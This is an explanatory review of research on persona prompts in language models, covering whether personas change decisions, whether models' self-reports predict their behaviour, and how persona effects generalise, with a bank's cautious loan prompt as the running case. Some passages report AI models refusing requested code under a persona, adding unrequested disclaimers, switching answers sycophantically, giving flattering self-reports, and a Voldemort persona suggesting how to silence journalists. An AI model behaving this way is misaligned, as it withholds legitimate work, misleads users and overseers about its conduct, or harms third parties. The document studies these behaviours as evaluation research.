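Zhang and colleagues ran each decision once with the card and once without it. They used a temperature of 0.7, which leaves considerable randomness in the sampling, so two draws from the same prompt could get different labels. In their formal argument, they treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of choices that the card changed, assuming that both draws get the same label if the card made no difference. They acknowledge sampling noise but say that classifying by label absorbs it.

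That seems too optimistic. A coarse label hides differences in wording, but a character can still oppose on one draw and press on the next. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the draw with the card in place, so the size of this error is unknown.

Random variation between draws could account for much of the measured efficacy. Kimi's adherence of 0.80 and efficacy of 0.16 are exactly what we would expect if the cards had no effect and the character took the called-for action with probability 0.8 at every decision point. Efficacy is the probability that the first draw lands on the called-for label and the second doesn't, which would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

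Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. Kimi's actual actions are in the implied set 80% of the time, while its default is in the set 72% of the time. If the cards had no effect, the two rates would be the same, because random draws move labels into the set as often as out of it. The gap is 8 points for Kimi, 2 for Gemini and 10 to 12 for the other four models. It is probably a safer estimate of the cards' net effect than efficacy is, although it misses any changes that cancel out.

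Zhang and colleagues also found that the cards made actions stronger on average, by 0.12 to 0.23 of a step on the scale for every model except Gemini. The way the decision points were chosen may explain part of this difference. The judge picked them by reading the finished stories, so it presumably favoured moments when a character did something striking. If the model generates the action again from such a moment, the new action will tend to be less striking even with the card still in place. Repeating each decision point once with the card would have measured this effect, and would have added fewer than 4,000 calls to the more than 111,000 in the experiment.

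Other features of the design make the cards look weaker than they are. Caspar's refusal comes in the thirteenth round of his story, so the model without his card can still read twelve rounds in which he acted in character. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-5.5 without any cards from the start. The stories then moved about half a point further from the original authors' versions on seven-point scales for plot intensity and for progress towards resolving the central tension, so the cards' influence on the earlier story evidently matters.

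The ANIMASK scale also hides changes, because it measures how hard characters push much more than what they push for. "Press" covers asking, proposing, cooperating, disclosing and negotiating, so a card that makes a character confess instead of bargain could transform the plot without changing the label.

The judge introduces errors of its own. The three authors labelled 300 decision points by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority at least as well as they agreed with one another. But the authors agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.51 on the actual label, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the points where they labelled both actions, the human labels gave an efficacy of 0.18 and the judge's gave 0.25. The authors deliberately included many disagreements between persona and default in the sample, so neither number applies to the whole study, but the judge seems to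 overstate efficacy.

Noise and the judge's errors are too small to explain the large gap between adherence and efficacy, but they make the exact efficacy figures unreliable. Those figures could be considerably higher with a finer scale.

### Games, where the choice is exact

Board games avoid several of these problems because moves can be compared without a judge. *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* gave a model 199 chess positions under a neutral prompt and three personas. The aggressive persona chose the same move as the neutral prompt 26.0% of the time, the defensive persona 17.0%, and the beginner persona, which focuses on material (the value of the pieces), 29.5%.

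The match rates mean little without knowing how often the model repeats its move when the neutral prompt is run again, because a chess position often has thirty or more legal moves, several of them about equally good. If the model repeats its move 90% of the time, the personas changed most of the moves, unlike in ANIMASK, but if the figure is 30%, the beginner persona changed almost nothing.

The differences between the personas are more informative. If no persona affected the moves, all of them would have about the same match rate, but the gap between 17.0% and 29.5% is roughly three standard errors with 200 calls per prompt. At least one of those two personas must have affected the moves.

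In chess, the personas changed the model's moves, but the changes didn't always match the named style. The aggressive persona scored highest on the measure of attacking play, but its moves were less accurate than the neutral prompt's. The defensive persona's moves were objectively the best, with 70.5% rated best or good. In ANIMASK, the characters mostly did what the persona called for, but they would have done so without it.

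*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six older models on Ludo, a dice game in which players race four pieces around a board and can capture each other's. It used 480 hand-built positions and ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Persona instructions mostly had weak effects, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the persona. Telling Claude 3.5 Haiku to play safely had the opposite effect. When it could either capture a piece or move to safety, it captured 66% of the time by default and 88% with the instruction.

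That reversal rests on only 40 positions and is one of many comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated it. It still exposes an assumption in ANIMASK, which counts a persona as effective only if the resulting action falls inside the implied set. A persona that pushes a choice in the wrong direction therefore adds nothing to efficacy, even though it changes the decision.

Jain and Kumar also tried a different conditioning signal, telling the models on identical boards that an opponent had recently captured one of their pieces. Qwen-Plus changed 33% of its moves and DeepSeek-Chat 20%, while the other four models changed between 0% and 6%. The low rates suggest that those four models had little random variation, and the higher rates show how differently models can react to the same sentence.

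### Medical personas and the urgency of care

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that a single sentence in the system prompt could greatly change the choices of medical language models. The researchers asked five models whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The patients were 1,466 emergency cases with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases. The system prompt gave the model a role, such as emergency physician or emergency nurse. The researchers compared these personas with a "helpful assistant" persona and with no persona.

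The emergency personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but often lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. These effects largely cancelled out, so an average over all patients would have hidden both.

The personas probably lowered the threshold for urgent care more than they improved the medical reasoning. They raised the share of patients the models sent to emergency care, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. Sending more patients there would help a group in which many need urgent treatment and harm a group in which few do. This could explain why only one group benefited, even though the decisions changed in both.

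Abdullahi and colleagues also tested a prompt similar to the bank's cautious one, describing the emergency physician as either "bold" or "cautious". With the 72-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT, the cautious physician chose emergency care for 72% of patients and the bold one for 69%. With MedGemma, the bold physician chose it more often, for 87% of patients compared with 85% for the cautious one. In both models, either adjective raised the rate slightly above the plain physician's, but the adjectives changed decisions much less than the job title did.

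The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling is an unlikely explanation, and the "helpful assistant" condition shows that not every persona would have had the same effect. But each persona had only one wording, so the differences of two or three points between bold and cautious could easily have come from rewording alone.

### Expert personas and tasks with right answers

Many prompt guides recommend telling a model that it is an expert. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each of six models, all now superseded, answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Repeating the questions makes it much easier to distinguish a persona's effect from random variation.

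On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved accuracy for any model. On the second set, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained about 9 points with an engineering expert persona, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Personas with little knowledge had clearer effects. The layperson, young child and toddler personas each made o4-mini less accurate on the science questions.

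This asymmetry makes sense if we ask what each persona calls for. An expert should give the right answer, which the model was already trying to give. If it knows the answer, the persona is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, a sentence about expertise can't supply the missing fact. A toddler should give a different answer from the default, so that persona has something to change. (One result went the other way: the "young child" prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's science score by about 10 points. Basil and colleagues call it a quirk of that model.)

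Personas could raise or lower accuracy substantially on individual questions, even though the effects mostly cancelled out. An expert persona can also change whether a model answers at all. When the persona's expertise didn't match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

The result also depends on what counts as a good answer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that detailed expert personas lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. On open-ended tasks, the personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including science and extracting information from text, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities.

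In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) found gains and losses within the same answers. They took real user requests that assigned the model a role, then made a second version of each without the role. Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. One pair of requests, about predicting sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". The model described a generic prediction method without the phrase, but with it, the model dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

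An LLM judge rated the answers with a role as showing more expert depth in seven of eight models, by about 1 to 20 percentage points. But the role also lowered the share of answers that met every constraint by 17 to 30 points in all eight models, an unwanted change in something the role didn't mention. A program checked the constraints, so a judge's taste can't explain the drop, and adjusting for length left it almost unchanged.

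### The librarian and the request for code

The librarian persona had a similar side effect in the coding study by Salomon and colleagues. Every task ended with a request for a complete code block, but Claude Opus supplied no code in 12 answers. In those answers, the model followed an implication of the persona over a direct instruction from the user.

Those 12 answers scored zero, which accounts for most of the fall in correctness under this persona. The other 48, which did contain code, must have averaged about 0.84, only somewhat below the 0.92 without a persona. A persona can evidently affect whether a model does a task much more than how well it does it.

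With the librarian persona, GPT-5.5 never refused and its correctness barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95, so only Opus acted on what being a librarian might imply. The minimalist engineer persona did affect GPT-5.5, shortening its answers by 25%, nearly as much as it shortened Opus's. But that biography mentioned that the engineer's code was usually short, so both models may have just followed a hint about length.

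It is less certain that this contrast extends to other coding tasks. When Salomon and colleagues treated the 12 tasks as the units of analysis, the difference between the models in how personas affected correctness was no longer significant (p = 0.116). The evidence for the disclaimers is stronger, because they appeared in most of Opus's librarian answers on every task.

### What decides whether a persona changes a choice

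Zhang and colleagues offer a simple model of how a persona and a default combine. In the present notation, it is

P(D = d | x, c) ∝ r(d | x, c) × w(d | x),

where r is how strongly the persona calls for decision d, and w is the model's own tendency to make it. The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a cautious prompt multiplies the odds of refusing a loan by five. If the model refuses a certain application 50% of the time without the prompt, it will refuse it 83% of the time with the prompt. A refusal rate of 10% rises to 36%, but 1% rises only to 5%, and 95% only to 99%. The same prompt changes the decision much more often when the model was undecided than when it already refused almost always or almost never.

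This would explain why expert personas add so little accuracy and why ANIMASK's characters sometimes stop short of crossing a line. It also fits a result from *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026), in which three models judged hate speech while playing people from different demographic groups. The personas mostly agreed with one another, and the models flagged too much content as harmful whichever persona they played.

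Distance from the default isn't enough to predict the effect, because the multiplier varies between models. If Opus would refuse 1% of those coding tasks without a persona, the librarian persona must have multiplied the odds of refusal by about 25 to reach 20%. With the same text, GPT-5.5 refused in none of its 59 answers, although its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%. The effect also depends on the task, since the emergency personas helped with one group of patients and did harm with another.

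The bank therefore needs to test its cautious prompt on the model it will use, with files like those it will receive, and include plenty of borderline ones. On files that the model would refuse anyway, the prompt will score perfectly for adherence but change no decisions. The bank should also run each file twice without the prompt, since the disagreement between those two runs shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

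## Whether a model's statements about itself predict its choices

Running every loan file through the model with and without the cautious prompt takes time and money, while asking the model how cautious it is takes seconds. Psychologists have long used questionnaires to predict what people will do. If a model's statements about itself (its self-report) predicted its choices as well as questionnaires predict people's, the bank could skip much of the testing.

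### Questionnaires and actions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, ranging from an open model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with statements about itself. The statements came from two questionnaires written for humans. One measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour to reach a goal.

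The models then did tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour directly. In the card task, 32 cards lie face down. Each good card adds points, while a bad card takes points away and ends the game. The model states in advance how many cards it will turn over, and a higher number means more risk. With three bad cards, for example, turning over four cards gives a 66% chance of avoiding all the bad ones, and turning over eight gives 41%.

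The conformity task asks the model for a yes or no answer to a moral dilemma, then repeats the dilemma with a user who favours the opposite answer. Switching answers counts as sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Other tasks measure stereotyped word associations and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Han and colleagues repeated the measurements 27 times per model, varying the system prompt and the temperature. They checked whether higher trait scores went with the behaviour expected from human studies, such as fewer cards when self-regulation is high. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the expected direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

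The 24% is more than chance should produce, so the scores may carry some information, unless the repeated runs are less independent than the tests assume. But higher self-reported agreeableness went with significantly less sycophancy among the small models and significantly more among the large ones. A relation opposite to the human one could also be useful if its direction were consistent. Only Qwen3-235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

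This test was hard to pass because a model's trait scores vary little between runs when only the sampling settings and a generic system prompt change, which makes any correlation difficult to detect. A persona should create larger differences, so the second experiment is more relevant to the bank. In it, Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona and used regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona had been in the prompt.

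An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e^β, with β = 3.95). The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (β = 0.03, p = 0.67). A reader could therefore tell which runs had the persona from the questionnaires, but hardly at all from the answers to the moral dilemmas.

The values depend on how the experimenters write the persona. Across three versions, β ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The sycophancy result was significant for at least one version, so some versions may have changed behaviour slightly. The gap was similar for a self-regulation persona, which raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on the number of cards.

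### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), largely the same group that ran the first study, argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that its questions were too general. Broad traits predict specific acts weakly in humans too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. An agreeable person may still refuse to change position on a moral dilemma. Questions about a specific act predict it better, and people's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47.

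The new questionnaire follows the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. One item covers whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. Kocielnik and colleagues gave both kinds of questionnaire to 11 models and followed each with a task in the same conversation. They did not tell the models to act consistently with their answers.

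The specific questions correlated with behaviour at about r = 0.40 across three tasks. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty (confidence in factual answers), 0.47 for conformity and 0.22 for the card task. An r of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation in behaviour. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

A fourth task, on implicit bias, gave a correlation of −0.59. The model had to sort words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups. Stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped sorting. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreeing with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That may be right, but an auditor who relied on the stated intentions would have wrongly expected less stereotyped sorting.

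The average also hides large differences between models. The pooled correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a questionnaire that predicts one model's choices may mislead about those of another model from the same company.

### A stable cause or an earlier answer

Suppose the bank's model writes that it intends to refuse doubtful applicants, then refuses one later in the same conversation. A stable common cause, such as the model's training, may have produced both the statement and the refusal. Alternatively, the questionnaire itself may have primed the refusal, because the question and the model's answer were still in the text it was reading.

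To separate these explanations, Kocielnik and colleagues ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with the same settings. This rules out priming, which can't carry over between conversations, while a common cause can still affect both results. They also measured how closely the self-reports from the two arrangements matched, and did the same for the behaviour. All the figures in the table are correlations.

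| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report across arrangements | Behaviour across arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Most of the correlation for honesty remained, as did the inverted correlation for implicit bias. The correlation for the card task was weak in both arrangements. The correlation for conformity disappeared because the models' behaviour changed while their descriptions of themselves stayed much the same.

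The questionnaire's design helps to explain this, because its items described a particular policy, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain, and the models tended to adopt that policy. After questions about independent judgement, almost no run showed any switching on the moral dilemmas, although several of the same models switched 75 to 100% of the time in a fresh conversation. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation could have missed nearly all of it.

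These high rates suggest another reason the agreeable persona had so little effect in the earlier study. If a model already gives way almost every time, the persona can barely raise that rate, as with many of the character cards in ANIMASK.

The correlations that remained need some caution. Pooled across tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The two conversations also shared a system prompt and a temperature, which could have produced a correlation without any underlying disposition in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional.

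They then replaced the varied sampling settings with 30 written personas to test whether a definite identity would make the models' actions match their words. The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation between self-report and behaviour did not return in any model that had lost it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

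A plausible explanation is that a persona description bears directly on questions about what the character is like, so the answers agree when the same description is in every prompt. The description contains much less about how the character would respond when a stranger disagrees about a moral dilemma, so the user's latest message may matter more there. Kocielnik and colleagues could not examine the internals of most of these models to check this explanation. A bank that gives its model a cautious persona could easily find that the model consistently describes itself as cautious but does not consistently make cautious decisions.

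### Four versions of Voldemort

Besides answering questionnaires, a model can say who it is, and Berczi and colleagues compared such claims with how models behave. Personascope gives a model 30 items and scores adoption depth and value drift, each from 0 to 1. The drift score comes mainly from answers to moral questions and harmful requests.

Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways. They put biographical examples in the prompt, wrote a short system prompt, fine-tuned the model on the character, or fine-tuned it so that the character appeared only with a special formatting tag. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in nearly the same terms when asked who they were, but their answers diverged when they were asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

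| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift | Answer about the journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuning with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggests restrictive media laws and criminal charges |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggests finding compromising secrets |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggests turning the public against them |

An introduction alone is therefore poor evidence of what the model will do, and a single answer about conduct can also mislead. The version with the tag gave harmful advice about journalists, but its average drift was as low as that of the version that refused.

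Drift also depended on small changes to the system prompt. The original told the model to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer everything in character. Three rewordings that kept an instruction to stay in character gave drift scores of 0.56 to 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone still produced an adoption depth of 0.85, but drift was only 0.18. For the bank, this suggests that "decide each application as a cautious lender would" may change more decisions than "you are a cautious lender", even if the model describes itself the same way under both.

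Berczi and colleagues found no case of high drift with low adoption in any of the personas and models they tried. This might mean that a model has to adopt a persona before the persona changes its conduct, but the drift score is too narrow to establish this. Five of its six components measure refusals of harmful requests or agreement with ordinary moral standards, so a model playing the physicist Marie Curie scores near zero however deeply it adopts the character.

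Most of the results also rest on only eight samples per question, although the four Voldemorts had 32. GPT-4.1 did all the main scoring, including the scoring of its own answers. As a check, Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four Voldemorts. Their adoption scores changed by at most 0.01, and the largest drift score fell from 0.64 to 0.58. This is reassuring for those four, but Berczi and colleagues did not repeat the check for the other personas.

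The wording of the questions made a bigger difference. One score was 0.80 when a leading question asked the model to step out of character and describe itself as the persona's subordinate aide, but 0.00 when the question was open. Another score, for how often Voldemort explains away knowledge he shouldn't have, fell from 0.94 to 0.55 with open wording. The headline scores use the open versions, but they still measure only what the model writes in character. Examining whether the model still represents the truth differently while playing a role requires probes of its activations.

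### Simulated people and their stated beliefs

Researchers increasingly use models to simulate participants in social experiments, so it matters whether a simulated person's behavior matches what the model says about that person. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this with the Trust Game. One player has $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, who receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The amount the first player sends measures trust.

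The researchers first asked three open models how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. They then had the models play the sender as 50 different people, and compared the predicted order of each trait's levels with the order in the game. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed.

When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation across traits was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models ranked the levels of openness correctly, but the correlation for education was negative for all three. Many of these correlations are based on very few levels. A trait with two levels, presumably including US citizenship, can score only 1 or −1, so chance alone would produce a perfect match half the time.

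When asked to predict dollar amounts, the models generally overstated how much a trait matters. The share of variation explained by openness differed by about 55 percentage points between the predictions and the game. A model can evidently describe a strong stereotype but follow it only weakly when it plays. The models' forecasts of their own moves in repeated games also mostly became less accurate over six rounds.

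Mannekote and colleagues also placed the model's stated beliefs in the prompt before the game. The correlation between beliefs and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers substituted slightly altered beliefs, the correlation was only 0.30 for the larger Llama and −0.14 for the smaller one. The Llama gains with the original beliefs look like priming within a conversation, but if the models simply copied any belief in the prompt, the altered beliefs should have predicted behaviour as well. Text about a character may guide behaviour best when it agrees with what the model would do anyway, though with so few traits and personas the difference could also be noise.

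Conversation is a more open-ended test. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave nine small open models demographic personas. They surveyed each simulated person alone about their view on a topic, such as taxes or Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and their openness to changing their mind. The simulated people then talked in pairs, and an LLM judge scored their final agreement from 1 to 5.

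The broad patterns were sensible. With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with identical views to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. Five of the nine models passed a test for this pattern, and seven passed a similar test for openness. But at most one model passed each of the four more detailed tests, and two of those tests had no passes.

Some of those failures are open to question. Pairs who shared a strong dislike scored 2.6 for agreement, while pairs who shared a strong liking scored 4.8. The simulated people may have quarrelled despite sharing a view, but the judge may also have mistaken dislike of the topic for disagreement with each other. Another test requires the topic to make no difference when pairs hold identical views. Like the exact null hypothesis in the Fisher experiment, that requirement is easy to reject with enough data, but the differences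 reached 0.71 points, which is not trivial.

Telling both speakers to take a firm stance raised agreement by 0.20 points among pairs with opposite views, when it should have lowered it. This effect is harder to explain away. The least open of these pairs also agreed the most. The models' general tendency to agree seems to have overridden the views they expressed in the survey. All nine models have at most 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But in ANIMASK, interviews with characters played by much stronger models also predicted poorly how far a card changed the characters' choices.

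### When a self-report is usable evidence

A model's self-report may be accurate only because the model knows how AI models generally behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know more about their own behaviour than about AI in general. The study measured 12 models on nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when a user pushes back. Each model then predicted its own rates for each subject or situation.

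Models' predictions of their own behaviour from a short description of the situation correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every exam subject. Seeing the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. But when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves did at least as well, at 0.35. The best predictor was an average of other models' measured behaviour, at 0.53.

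On two evaluations of rule-breaking by AI agents, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model, yet self-reports from a description correlated with behaviour at only 0.01 and 0.08. Exam ability is a weaker test of self-reports because models perform nearly alike on it, which leaves little individual difference to predict.

The self-reports were also flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable gain in the accuracy of their self-reports, though the study can't rule out a small one. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models had partly learned to describe how they behaved before the training.

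Questions designed for language models don't seem to solve the problem either. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around habits such as refusing too often and adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers were reliable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behavior was only 0.09. Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, but it concerns wording more than decisions. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings and only 0.18 with human ratings, so an LLM judge's agreement with a self-report is weak evidence that the self-report is accurate.

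Kocielnik and colleagues still think self-reports can help people choose between models, because differences between models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour. Contreras's results for 25 models offer little support for this view. Whether self-reports help probably depends on the behaviour, and only a comparison with models' real choices can show which behaviours they predict.

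If the bank wants to use self-reports, it should ask the model about the decision itself, for example what share of a particular group of borderline applications it would refuse. It should ask in a separate conversation from the one in which the model reads the files, both without the cautious prompt and with several wordings of it. It also needs to measure actual refusals on a sample, and to check that the model's answers about itself predict them better than its answers to the same question about AI systems in general. If they do, the bank can use the self-reports to decide which other groups of files to test first.

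Without that check, a self-report is still a quick way to find out whether the prompt has reached the model. If a model with the cautious prompt describes itself as a risk-taker, something has probably gone wrong, but the bank learns little about the model's loan decisions if it describes itself as cautious. Because self-reports tend to be flattering, a model's statement that it would break a rule deserves more attention than a statement that it wouldn't.

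## Whether the change carries over to new questions, wordings and opposing instructions

Even if the bank measures loan decisions directly, it can only measure them on the files it has. Next month's files will be different, someone will edit the system prompt, and a branch manager may add an instruction that conflicts with it. If the cautious prompt has changed how the model weighs risk, its effect on the old files should help predict its effect on new ones. If the model only reacts to a particular phrase, rewording the prompt could remove the effect.

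### Log-odds contrasts

Percentages are awkward for comparing a prompt's effect on different questions, because a decision that is already nearly certain has little room to move. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, use log odds instead. They give a model two prompts that differ in one attribute of the persona, such as its tolerance for risk, and have it choose between answers A and B. For question q and persona P, the log odds are

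z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P),

and the effect of changing the attribute from v₂ to v₁ is the contrast

d = z(q, P with v₁) − z(q, P with v₂).

Suppose the bank's model approves a file with probability 0.62 under a risk-tolerant persona and 0.35 under a risk-averse one. The log odds are log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49 and log(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, so the contrast, which is the difference between them, is 1.11. Since e^1.11 is about 3, the risk-tolerant persona triples the odds of approval. On a weaker file that the risk-averse persona approves 5% of the time, the same contrast raises approval to 14%. Approval rises by 27 points on the first file and 9 on the second, but the persona's influence on the log odds is the same. If a persona multiplies the model's default tendencies, as in the formula from the ANIMASK study, subtracting one persona's log odds from the other's cancels out the default.

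Zhou and colleagues measured these contrasts for 57 attributes, from age and occupation to sleep quality, using 287 short statements such as "You accept moderate risk." They fitted their predictions on 181 questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements, and tested them on 45 new ones. They studied seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, with 7 to 9 billion parameters per model. These are small open models, and they measured the probabilities of a single answer letter, so the results may not hold for larger models or for decisions written out in full.

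### Predicting the effect on new questions

The main experiment asks how post-training changes persona effects. Let x be a contrast in the base model and y the contrast for the same question after training. The prediction is ŷ = gx, where the multiplier g is called a gain. With a gain of 1.5, a contrast of 1.11 in the base model predicts 1.67 in the trained one. The simplest version has one gain for everything, while a richer version has a separate gain for each of the 171 combinations of attribute and type of question. Leaving out the weights that balance the categories, the score is

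Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²,

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that the persona has no effect.

On the new questions, a single gain scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Separate gains raised the score by 0.031 for OLMo-3 and 0.013 for Qwen2.5, but the improvement for the other five pairs was not significant under the strictest test. Even for OLMo-3, the typical error fell by only about 4%. Still, the improvement shows that training changes some effects differently from others. OLMo-3's first stage of fine-tuning strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question.

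This kind of prediction is limited because the prediction for a new question starts from the base model's reaction to that question. The relation between two versions of a model carries over, but a bank could not use it to predict how a persona would affect the model's reaction to a file that no version had read.

Results from other models helped much less. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled one trained model's contrasts to predict another's, the median score was 0.47. Using another model's gains instead of a single gain brought a median improvement of only 0.0003 across 42 combinations of source and target, even with two parameters adjusted to the target. A bank that switches models will probably need to measure its prompt's effect again.

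### What survives a rewording

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether persona effects persist within one post-trained model when the prompt is reworded. The original prompt addressed the model as the persona and asked which option it would choose. The new prompt described a respondent in the third person and asked for that person's selection. Here x is the contrast under the original wording and y is the contrast under the new wording, again on new questions. The table gives the Q² scores.

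| Model | Old contrasts reused unchanged | Old contrasts with one rescaling | Separate gains fitted to the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tülu | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In five of the six models, most of the persona's effect remained after the rewording. In the sixth, Qwen3, the rewording mainly changed the overall strength of the effects, and after one rescaling the original effects predicted the new ones again. So these personas were doing more than triggering a reaction to particular words. But in the other five models, using the original effects unchanged as predictions left 19 to 31% of the squared size of the new effects unexplained. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the probabilities came directly from the models.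 The effect on any single question therefore depends noticeably on the phrasing.

The finer pattern of gains from post-training carried over less well to a new prompt format. Zhou and colleagues compared the gains fitted under two prompt formats with different wording and different worked examples. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.99, but they were calculated without subtracting the mean, so a large shared average can hide the differences between attributes.

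If the mean isn't subtracted, the correlation between gains under two wordings can be high even when the order of the attributes reverses. For example, if two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one, the correlation is 0.98. When Zhou and colleagues subtracted the shared mean, their correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. After a rewording, gains fitted to the new prompt predicted new questions better than the old gains did in all six pairs, by 0.008 to 0.039. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable", but most of the effects carried over, so the phrase better describes the fine pattern of gains.

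New gains fitted on eight questions per attribute gave worse predictions than the old gains in all 12 settings tested. They usually became better than the old gains at 16 to 32 questions. If the bank rewords its prompt and re-estimates the effect on each type of loan from only a few files, the new estimates may be worse than the old ones.

Adding other text to the prompt can matter more than rewording. Zhou and colleagues added single trait sentences to full personal profiles or changed single fields in them. In the base models, the effects were only 2 to 10% of their size in a short prompt. The experiment can't separate the effect of the surrounding text's meaning from that of its length or the sentence's position, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation. Still, Rauba and colleagues also detected fewer persona effects in longer prompts. The bank should test its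 cautious sentence inside the full system prompt it will use.

### Training a preference and prompting against it

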